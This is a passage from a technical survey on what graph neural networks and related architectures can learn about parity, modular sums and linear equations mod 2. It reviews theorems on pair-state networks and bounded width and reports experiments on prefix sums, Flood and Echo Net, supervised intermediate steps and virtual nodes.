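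The theorem rules out only some linear algebra. Dawar notes that counting logic can express whether a square matrix mod 2 has an inverse, and can define the inverse. A square system whose matrix has an inverse has exactly one solution, and counting logic can use the inverse to find it. The four-node system, by contrast, has either no solution or eight, depending on the total charge.

An operator that computes a matrix's rank, the smallest number of rows whose sums produce all the others, also removes the obstacle. A system has a solution exactly when adding the right-hand sides as an extra column leaves the rank unchanged. But Dawar reports that with a basic rank operator for one prime, the logic cannot express whether equations modulo another prime have a solution.

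### Networks with a state for every pair

A pair-state network can do considerably more than an ordinary GNN. The starting state of a pair $(i, j)$ can record the labels of both nodes, whether an edge joins them and whether they are the same node. Mohsenvand's version updates these states using counts over all possible third nodes $k$:

$$N(i, j) = \sum_k A(i, k)\, B(k, j)$$

where $A$ and $B$ are learned tests with the result 0 or 1. The count is the number of third nodes that pass both tests.

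If both tests check for an edge, $N(i, j)$ is the number of neighbours that $i$ and $j$ have in common. Two neighbouring nodes have one common neighbour in a triangle and none in a ring of six. A pair-state network can therefore distinguish two separate triangles from a ring of six after one round, whereas an ordinary GNN without extra information cannot do so after any number of rounds.

FloydNet replaces the counts with a weighted average, in which the current state of $(i, j)$ determines how much weight each third node gets. Yu and colleagues prove that, if the network starts only from the graph's labels and edges, it can distinguish no more than the pair version of colour refinement can.

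Another test of this used BREC, a collection of 400 pairs of different graphs that ordinary colour refinement cannot tell apart. FloydNet distinguished 67.5 per cent of them, the same ones as the pair procedure. A version with a state for every three nodes distinguished 95.0 per cent, and one with a state for every four nodes distinguished 99.8 per cent.

Larger groups take much more computation. On a graph with 64 nodes, one round combines states in about 262,000 ways for pairs, 17 million for triples, and 1.1 billion for groups of four. No fixed group size is enough for the equations of Atserias and colleagues, because no fixed number of variables is enough for them.

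Extra rounds do not help because the pair procedure eventually stops making new distinctions. Every round before that point splits at least one group of identically coloured pairs, and with only $n^2$ pairs there can be fewer than $n^2$ such rounds. If two systems still have matching colours then, the network's states match after any number of further rounds.

### Bounded width as the dividing line

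Mohsenvand concludes from these results that a pair-state network given no position numbers can decide a class of constraint problems on instances of every size if and only if the class has bounded width. When constraints involve three or more variables, the input must also include a separate item for each constraint, as the graph construction above does for each equation.

If a class has bounded width, the network can carry out pair checking directly. For each pair of variables, it stores which combinations of values it has ruled out so far. Let $F_{xy}$ be this set for $x$ and $y$. The network adds $(a, b)$ to it if there is a third variable $z$ such that, for every value $c$,

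$$(a, c) \in F_{xz} \quad\text{or}\quad (c, b) \in F_{zy}$$

The difficulty is that the network can apply only one test to $(x, z)$ and one to $(z, y)$ at a time, while this condition mixes the two separately for every value of $c$. Mohsenvand's solution is to give each way of dividing the values between the two sides its own pair of tests. With the values 0 and 1, there are four divisions:

| Ruled out together with $a$ | Ruled out together with $b$ |
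|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | none |
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 |
| none | 0 and 1 |

There are also four possible combinations $(a, b)$, so 16 pairs of tests are enough for problems with two values. The weights do not depend on instance size.

The general bound on the number of rounds is very loose, at about a million for 500 variables with two values each. 2-SAT needs far fewer, because each round can join two chains of implications and double their length. A contradiction involving chains of 511 implications takes only nine rounds.

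No such network can decide a class without bounded width, even with a separate set of weights for each instance size. This half of the criterion relies on the theorem of Atserias and colleagues and applies to parity equations with three variables. For constraints on more than two variables, one step of Mohsenvand's proof is only sketched, a standard argument that extends the result to inputs that represent each constraint as a separate item.

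### Tests on 500 variables

Mohsenvand trained pair-state networks to say whether an instance had a solution, using only yes-or-no answers and no hints. Half of the test instances had a solution. The training instances had 2 to 16 variables for 2-SAT and 3 to 32 for two-colouring. Each problem had three training runs with different random seeds.

On instances with 500 variables, all three two-colouring networks answered every question correctly. Two of the three 2-SAT networks did too, and the third made one error. The hardest 2-SAT instances contained contradictions 256 to 511 implications deep, compared with at most 16 in training. The number of rounds needed to get every instance right grew slowly, from 6 with 24 variables to 10–12 with 500, roughly in line with the doubling argument.

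These results depended heavily on how Mohsenvand trained the networks. An earlier 2-SAT network, trained with more rounds than it needed and a higher learning rate, got only 55 per cent of the 500-variable instances right. It could follow contradictions to a depth of about 24 to 31 implications, and running it for longer did not help. Lowering the learning rate alone raised the score to 68 per cent. Mohsenvand got the large improvement by also reducing the number of rounds, to 7 or 8 for the largest training instances. A rule that extended chains by one implication at a time could not solve the training set in so few rounds, so training favoured a rule that doubled the chains' length. The first two-colouring network, trained at the higher learning rate, gave the same answer to every question.

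Mohsenvand built solvable and unsolvable systems of parity equations on two graphs, one formed by the corners and edges of a cube and the other the ten-node Petersen graph. Every node in both graphs has three neighbours. For each of 20 settings of the weights, the network's outputs for the solvable and unsolvable systems were identical after every round. The output did change when a system contained an obvious contradiction, so it depended on the input.

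The paper's main text describes this as a result for a trained network, but its figure and list of experiments specify random, untrained weights. The experiment therefore confirms the theorem on two examples but does not test what a network can learn. Training would make no difference for these two systems, because the network gives the same output for both whatever its weights, and that output cannot be correct for both.

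### What node names change

The limit applies only to networks that see no names or position numbers, so it does not restrict scores on CLRS-30, which supplies positions.

If the nodes of a GNN have unique names, unlimited states and sufficiently powerful update functions, each node can collect the entire system of equations, as in the LOCAL model, and solve it by Gaussian elimination. For a connected graph with 1,000 nodes and three edges at each, the system has 1,500 unknowns. Each unknown's name takes 11 bits, so every node would have to store about 34,000 bits to list all the equations.

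Names also help the network choose which unknown to eliminate first, since it can start with the lowest name. Without names, many unknowns in a highly symmetric system look identical, and the network cannot single one out.

Many systems are not symmetric enough for this to matter. Cai and colleagues note that two variables suffice to identify almost all graphs, so colour refinement can usually tell a random graph apart from every other graph. The theorem shows that a network without names must fail on some systems, but not how often it would fail on typical ones.

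A network that can express the task may still fail to learn it. Mohsenvand also trained a network on parity equations with position numbers, using graphs with 4 to 8 nodes. It got 45.8 per cent of its training instances right, and 50 per cent on graphs twice as large, no better than guessing. Position numbers were not enough for this network, even on very small systems, but a single experiment cannot rule out that another design or training method would work.

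### Constraint solvers trained in 2026

Other message-passing networks have done well on constraint problems. In *Tiny Recursive Message Passing*, Salvatori, Forasassi and colleagues (2026) trained small recurrent GNNs on Sudoku, mazes, random logical formulas and the N-queens puzzle, which requires placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. One network with 16,000 parameters solved about 99 per cent of a set of very hard Sudokus. Another, trained on 30-by-30 mazes, solved 81 per cent of 90-by-90 mazes when it ran for long enough.

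None of these tasks consists of parity equations, but 3-SAT includes them as special cases. Each 3-SAT constraint requires at least one of three conditions to hold. The equation $x + y + z = 1$ rules out four of the eight combinations of values, so it can be written as four 3-SAT constraints, each ruling out one combination. The four-node system therefore becomes a 3-SAT formula with 6 variables and 16 constraints, and no network covered by the theorem can be right about every 3-SAT formula. Random formulas, such as those in the experiments, rarely contain these groups of four matching constraints.

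On random 3-SAT, Salvatori and colleagues trained a network on formulas with 40 to 200 variables and tested it on ones with 200 to 300. A single run solved 17.7 per cent of the test formulas, compared with 11.3 per cent for NeuroSAT, an older GNN. Adding random noise to the network's state and choosing the best of 64 runs raised this to 44.8 per cent. These errors are weak evidence about parity, since 3-SAT is NP-hard and the test formulas were much larger than most of the training formulas.

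The task in these tests was also different, because every formula had a solution and the network had to find one. Symmetry can be an obstacle here too, even when a solution obviously exists. In the single equation $x + y = 1$, the two unknowns look alike. A deterministic network without names for the unknowns gives them the same value, so their sum is 0 mod 2.

Random choices can break this tie. The noise in the 64 runs can push $x$ and $y$ towards different values. Another version of the solver repeatedly picks an undecided variable at random, fixes its value and works out the consequences, restarting if it reaches a conflict. If it fixes $x$ at 1, $y$ has to be 0. But on the four-node system with one odd charge, it would keep restarting until it ran out of time, because it checks every assignment before returning it and cannot prove that no solution exists.

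## What makes modular and other global tasks learnable

Random choices help a network when two unknowns look alike, but most modular tasks need other help. Adding labels in a fixed order lets the network avoid double counting and large counts. Training on intermediate steps strengthens a weak training signal, and connections that bypass the graph's edges shorten the distance messages must travel.

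### Adding residues along a rooted tree

In a tree with seven nodes, the root A has the children B and C, B has the children D and E, and C has the children F and G. Each node keeps its label $x_v$ and recomputes its residue in every round:

$$r_v \leftarrow \Big(x_v + \sum_{u \in \mathrm{children}(v)} r_u\Big) \bmod 3$$

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
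| After round 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| After round 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

In round 1, B computes 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, which is 1 mod 3, and C computes 2 + 0 + 2 = 4 and also gets 1. A gets 0, but this is provisional because A is still using its children's old values. In round 2, A computes 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 and gets 1. This is correct because the labels add up to 10, which is 1 mod 3. Further rounds don't change any of the values.

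No label is counted twice, because every node has only one parent and each round replaces the old residue instead of adding to it. Nodes can update before their children finish, as long as they keep their original labels.

The numbers also stay small. A node with at most two children adds at most three numbers, none larger than 2, so the sum $s$ never exceeds 6. Five ReLU units compute its remainder exactly:

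$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s) - 3\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(s-2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(s-3)\big) - 3\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(s-5) - \mathrm{ReLU}(s-6)\big)$$

These five units work for trees of any size whose nodes have at most two children. A readout over 1,000 such labels would have to handle sums of up to 2,000.

The tree thus turns a global task into a propagation task, although it does not shorten distances.

### Recurrent networks on prefix sums

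A path with one marked end is the simplest rooted tree. If the residues travel away from the mark, each node ends up with a prefix sum, which is the sum of all labels from the marked end to itself. For the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, the prefix sums mod 2 are 1, 1, 0, 1, and the last is the parity of the whole path.

In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) trained networks on this task using 10,000 strings of 32 bits. Each layer combined a position only with its two neighbours, much as in a path graph, though the networks were not GNNs. The recurrent versions repeated one block of four layers.

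These networks solved only 25 to 35 per cent of 40-bit strings when they ran for the 9 to 11 repetitions used in training, but more than 90 per cent when they ran for extra repetitions. Networks of similar depth whose layers did not share weights solved 22 to 25 per cent, and the best of several much deeper ones, with 132 to 528 layers, solved 53 per cent.

A network with 44 layers can carry information across 44 positions, so distance was not the main problem. The shared weights seem to have made the network more likely to learn a step it could usefully repeat. In an example that Schwarzschild and colleagues plotted, the early bits of the answer settled first and the last bits at the end, as they would if a person added the bits in order. Training was unstable, and they kept only networks that fitted the training data perfectly, so their results do not show how often training succeeds.

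Their layers could treat the left and right neighbours differently, whereas a GNN has to infer the direction from the mark. It can do this with a breadth-first search that carries a bit. The marked node's answer is its own bit. Once a node has an answer, each neighbour without one adds that answer to its own bit, mod 2, and keeps the result as its answer.

*Learning Graph Algorithms With Recurrent Graph Neural Networks* (2022), by Grötschla, Mathys and Wattenhofer, trained recurrent GNNs on small graphs and applied them to much larger graphs. It identifies three techniques that help: skip connections, which carry earlier values past later layers; regularisation of the nodes' states; and messages computed from the states at both ends of an edge.

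Mathys and colleagues later tested a network of this kind on three tasks from that paper: computing prefix sums mod 2 on a path, finding the parity of each node's distance from a marked source, and deciding whether a node in a tree lies on the path between two marked nodes. They trained on 1,024 graphs of 10 nodes each. The table gives average results for prefix sums over five runs, in per cent.

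| Network | Length of run | Correct nodes, 10-node paths | Correct nodes, 100-node paths | Fully correct 100-node paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN, a GNN with a sum aggregator | 5 rounds | 78 | 53 | 0 |
| Pointer Graph Network | 1.2 rounds per node | 94 | 52 | 0 |
| Recurrent GNN | 1.2 rounds per node | 100 | 93 | 66 |
| Flood and Echo Net, starting at the mark | 2 phases | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Distance almost fully explains GIN's scores. In five rounds, only the marked node and the next five can receive all the bits they need. If the network gets these six right and guesses the rest, it should score 80 per cent on 10 nodes and 53 per cent on 100. The Pointer Graph Network had enough rounds to cover the whole path and still did no better on 100 nodes, so having enough rounds does not ensure that a network learns the right rule.

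The recurrent GNN often found a rule that also worked on longer paths, but its results varied widely between runs. It did worse on the parity of distances, getting 95 per cent of nodes right on 100-node graphs and 78 per cent on 1,000-node graphs. It got none of the 1,000-node graphs entirely right. The paper labels the 100-node results as path finding in one table and as distances in another. The distance label fits better, because the simpler networks' accuracy falls to about 50 per cent on the largest graphs, as it would if they were guessing a parity.

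Mathys and colleagues used remainders to make these tasks easier. Without them, the sums and distances would grow beyond the training range on larger graphs. Taking remainders therefore helps when nodes do it at every step, even though it causes great difficulty after a readout.

### Sending messages out and back

The Flood and Echo Net has a built-in order for updating nodes. Ordinary code first calculates every node's distance from the origin, the node where the computation starts. In the flooding part of a phase, nodes one step from the origin update first, then those two steps away, and so on. In the echo part, messages return in the opposite order. One phase covers the whole graph and sends only a few messages along each edge, whereas a standard GNN sends messages along every edge in every round.

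Mathys and colleagues found that when the marked end was the origin, the network also did well on prefix sums over 1,000 nodes, a hundred times the training size. One phase is not enough when the origin is random, because nodes beyond the origin receive their flooding messages before the bits on the other side have reached the origin. Their outputs can only be guesses. On a 100-node path, the best possible average score with one phase is 75.75 per cent. The trained network reached 75.39, so it had learned to use nearly all the information it received. A second phase supplies the missing bits, and the network then solved 99 per cent of 100-node paths with a random origin.

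An order based on distance still allows double counting on some graphs. In the ring P, Q, R, S with P as the origin, R's bit can reach P through both Q and S during the echo and cancel mod 2. To prevent this, R needs something that lets it choose one parent, such as node names. It could also send half its bit along each route, but nodes would then have to store fractions instead of a fixed set of residues. Prefix sums on a path do not test for this problem, because every node has only one route to the marked end.

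The same order helps with some other global quantities. A node's eccentricity is its distance from the farthest node. Flooding can measure the distances, and the echo can bring back the largest. On SALSA-CLRS random graphs with 1,600 nodes, the Flood and Echo Net got 81.5 per cent of eccentricities right in one phase, compared with 64.6 per cent for the Pointer Graph Network. Both scored 0 on planar graphs of that size. On Dijkstra's algorithm, the Flood and Echo Net did much worse than the Pointer Graph Network on the random graphs, with 59.6 per cent of nodes correct compared with 92.2 per cent. This is probably because a shortest path by length can have many edges, so it need not follow the order in which the flood reaches the nodes. More phases improved the score.

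### Training on the intermediate values

In task (a), the directed edges supply an order. Altabaa and colleagues trained transformers on this task with arithmetic mod 23. Their example graph has three layers: four starting values, three values computed from these, and two final values.

Their best network combines four components:

- **Repetition.** The network applies the same block again and again, and the number of repetitions grows with the depth of the graph.
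- **Supervised steps.** Training checks the values after every repetition.
- **Discrete states.** After each repetition, the network rounds its internal state to a choice of symbol type, variable name, operation and value. It then starts the next repetition from these choices alone.
- **Error correction.** During training, a random process occasionally replaces some values with wrong ones, and the network has to repair them.

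The training loss for the supervised steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ \sum_{i:\,\mathrm{depth}(i)\le t} \ell\big(\hat y_i^{(t)},\, y_i\big)$$

where $\hat y_i^{(t)}$ is the network's prediction for node $i$ after repetition $t$, $y_i$ is the correct value, and $\ell$ measures the error. The condition on depth means that training penalises only values the network could already have computed. In the example, it checks the four starting values after the first repetition, adds the next three after the second, and adds the last two after the third.

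All the networks were trained on graphs with at most 32 nodes, and a graph counts as solved only if the network gets every value right. A network that got each value right 99 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would solve only 28 per cent of graphs with 128 nodes.

| Training method | Result |
|---|---|
| Final values only | Fails on all but small graphs, even within the training range |
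| Steps written out as text | Nearly perfect up to 32 nodes, with some success up to about 40 |
| Repetition and supervised steps | Better than text, but declines slowly as graphs grow |
| The same with discrete states | Much better on large graphs |
| The same with error correction | Nearly perfect at every size tested, up to 128 nodes |

Discrete states probably help as they do in Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's networks, by stopping small errors from building up. Rounding cannot repair a value that has already become the wrong residue, but the network can recompute that value from its parents in the next repetition. Error correction worked only when the repeated block had more layers, perhaps because the network has to detect a mistake and continue the calculation in the same repetition.

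The comparison adds the components one after another, so it does not measure the effect of each one separately. For example, it does not include discrete states or error correction without supervised steps. The final-answer networks also used a fixed number of repetitions, so missing supervision is not the only cause of their failure.

Altabaa and colleagues also examined a two-layer version with discrete states. Its first attention layer copies the names of a node's parents, and its second uses those names to look up the parents' values. The last part sums as many as three values using terms such as $\cos(2\pi a(x+y+z)/23)$, where $a$ is a whole number. The network learned these periodic functions during training, even though its activation function is not periodic.

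Larger graphs mainly increase the number of steps and the amount of text the network has to search. They add no new combinations of values, because three residues mod 23 have only 12,167 possible combinations. They also add no new names, because even the small training graphs drew their names at random from the full list of 128. A GNN would not need to search the text, because the edges deliver the parents' values directly.

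### Intermediate steps as text

A scratchpad lets a language model write out intermediate results before answering. In one type, the agnostic scratchpad, the training loss depends only on the final answer, and the model can write anything before it. Abbe and colleagues extend their impossibility proof for the cycle task to agnostic scratchpads, so having room to write does not by itself make that task learnable.

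The supervised steps in an educated scratchpad can lower a task's globality degree. Models trained with such a scratchpad may still fail on longer inputs, for example if they rely on how far apart symbols are in the text.

An inductive scratchpad breaks the solution into a series of states, and the model produces each state by applying the same rule to the question and the previous state. For parity, a state can hold the current position and the parity so far. This is the same rule that computes parity along a path, except that the states are written as text instead of stored in nodes. Models trained on parities of up to 30 bits generalised to 50 or 55 bits, whereas an earlier scratchpad method extended the length by about 10 bits. On addition, inductive scratchpads generalised from 10 to 18 digits with one format and from 4 to 26 with another.

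Supervised steps can help even more when the selection of bits is hidden, as in task (c). Suppose nodes A to E hold 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 and the hidden selection is A, B and C. The running parity starts at 0 and becomes 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 over the five nodes. A, C and D all hold a 1, but the parity flips only at A and C, so A and C belong to the selection and D does not. B and E hold 0, so this example does not show whether they belong.

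With random bits, each example settles about half of the nodes, so the chance that a particular node remains unsettled after ten examples is below one in a thousand. Gradient descent may need exponentially many steps if it learns from final answers alone. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* proves a corresponding result for transformers with supervised intermediate parities. But supplying the intermediate parities requires knowing the selection, so the method can only teach a rule that is already known.

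Another option is to mark the selected bits in the input. Abbe and colleagues expect that a transformer could probably learn the parity of about $\log n$ selected bits with these marks, but could not learn it without them. This option also requires knowing in advance which bits are selected, which is the hard part of the task.

### Shortcuts across the graph

A virtual node is an extra node linked to every other node. It puts any two nodes at most two steps apart, so a network needs far fewer rounds of message passing. In a graph with 1,600 nodes, it adds 1,600 edges, while a complete graph of that size has about 1.28 million. The number of edges in a complete graph grows quadratically with the number of nodes, which Minder and colleagues identify as the main drawback of using complete graphs in CLRS-30.

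A virtual node with a sum aggregator removes the long distance and receives each label exactly once. But it also removes the order that kept the numbers small, so, like a readout, it has to take the remainder of one large count.

A virtual node does not break symmetry either, because it connects to all nodes in the same way. If we add a virtual node to a graph made of two separate triangles and another to a six-node ring, a GNN without node names still cannot tell the two graphs apart.

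Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's GNN used a virtual node, but it also had supervised steps and discrete states, and none of its tasks involved a residue. Its perfect scores are therefore not evidence that a virtual node helps with modular sums.

A readout in every round also removes distance and double counting as obstacles, and a recurrent network can then reduce the total over several rounds. Rosenbluth and Grohe's theorem shows that suitable finite-precision weights exist, but not that training finds them.

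Attention between all nodes also connects distant nodes directly, but it normally computes a weighted average. Like a mean aggregator, it therefore struggles with parity, because marking one more node flips the parity but barely changes the average in a large graph.

Attention is better suited to fetching information from a particular place. On the ECHO benchmark, a graph transformer accurately predicted distances from a marked source but was no better than ordinary GNNs at predicting eccentricity. In experiments by Altabaa and colleagues, every network could attend to the whole input, but those trained only on final values failed even at input sizes included in training, and their attention became more spread out as the input grew.

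A hierarchy of nodes could keep both the distances and the sums small. Suppose ordinary code divides 1,024 nodes into groups of four, adds a new node for each group, and then groups the new nodes the same way until a single root remains. This takes five levels, and no node adds more than four residues. Each label has exactly one route to the root, so no label is counted twice.

*Graph Hierarchical Recurrence for Long-Range Generalization* (2026) uses a simpler version with one smaller graph, which has about a quarter as many nodes as the original. One of its tests is finding shortest paths in random graphs of 300 to 350 nodes, with distances of up to 21 steps in training and up to 40 in testing. Each network passes messages along the original edges for 30 rounds, and the hierarchical versions add 6 operations on the smaller graph. The 30 rounds alone could not carry a message from the source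 to nodes more than 30 steps away. However, this test does not require computing a remainder.

### Which remedies work for which task

The table lists the experimental evidence for each remedy, together with one proof. In task (b), the final total of a prefix sum counts as the answer for the whole graph.

| Task | Fixed order | Supervised steps | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Values along a directed acyclic graph | The edges supply the order. GNNs: no experiment found | Works for transformers, from 32 to 128 nodes (Altabaa and colleagues). GNNs: no experiment found | Attention with final values only: fails on all but small graphs (Altabaa and colleagues) |
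| (b) Sum of all labels mod $m$ | Works on marked paths mod 2, from 10 to 1,000 nodes (Mathys and colleagues). Other graphs or larger $m$: no experiment found | Works for parity in text, from 30 to 50–55 bits (Abbe and colleagues). GNNs: no experiment found | Sine units work on label counts given as input (Huang and Li). Virtual node or readout on a graph: no experiment found |
| (c) Parity over a hidden selection | No experiment found | Proof for transformers. GNNs: no experiment found | Readout: fails on 15-node graphs (Kiani and colleagues) |
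| (d) Equations mod 2 | No experiment found | No experiment found | Pair states with position numbers: fail on graphs with 4 to 8 nodes (Mohsenvand) |

Task (d) has a special case that reduces to the parity of the charges on a connected graph. A fixed order is enough for this case, because the nodes can add their charges along a tree. General systems can't be solved this way.

For task (b) on a general graph with a marked root, one experiment would be to train a network first to choose a parent for each node and then to add residues along the resulting tree. GNNs already predict parents well on many graphs, and some of their mistakes would not change the answer. If a node chooses a different neighbour that is also closer to the root, its label still reaches the root exactly once. But if two nodes choose each other as parents, their labels never reach the root, and the answer may be wrong.
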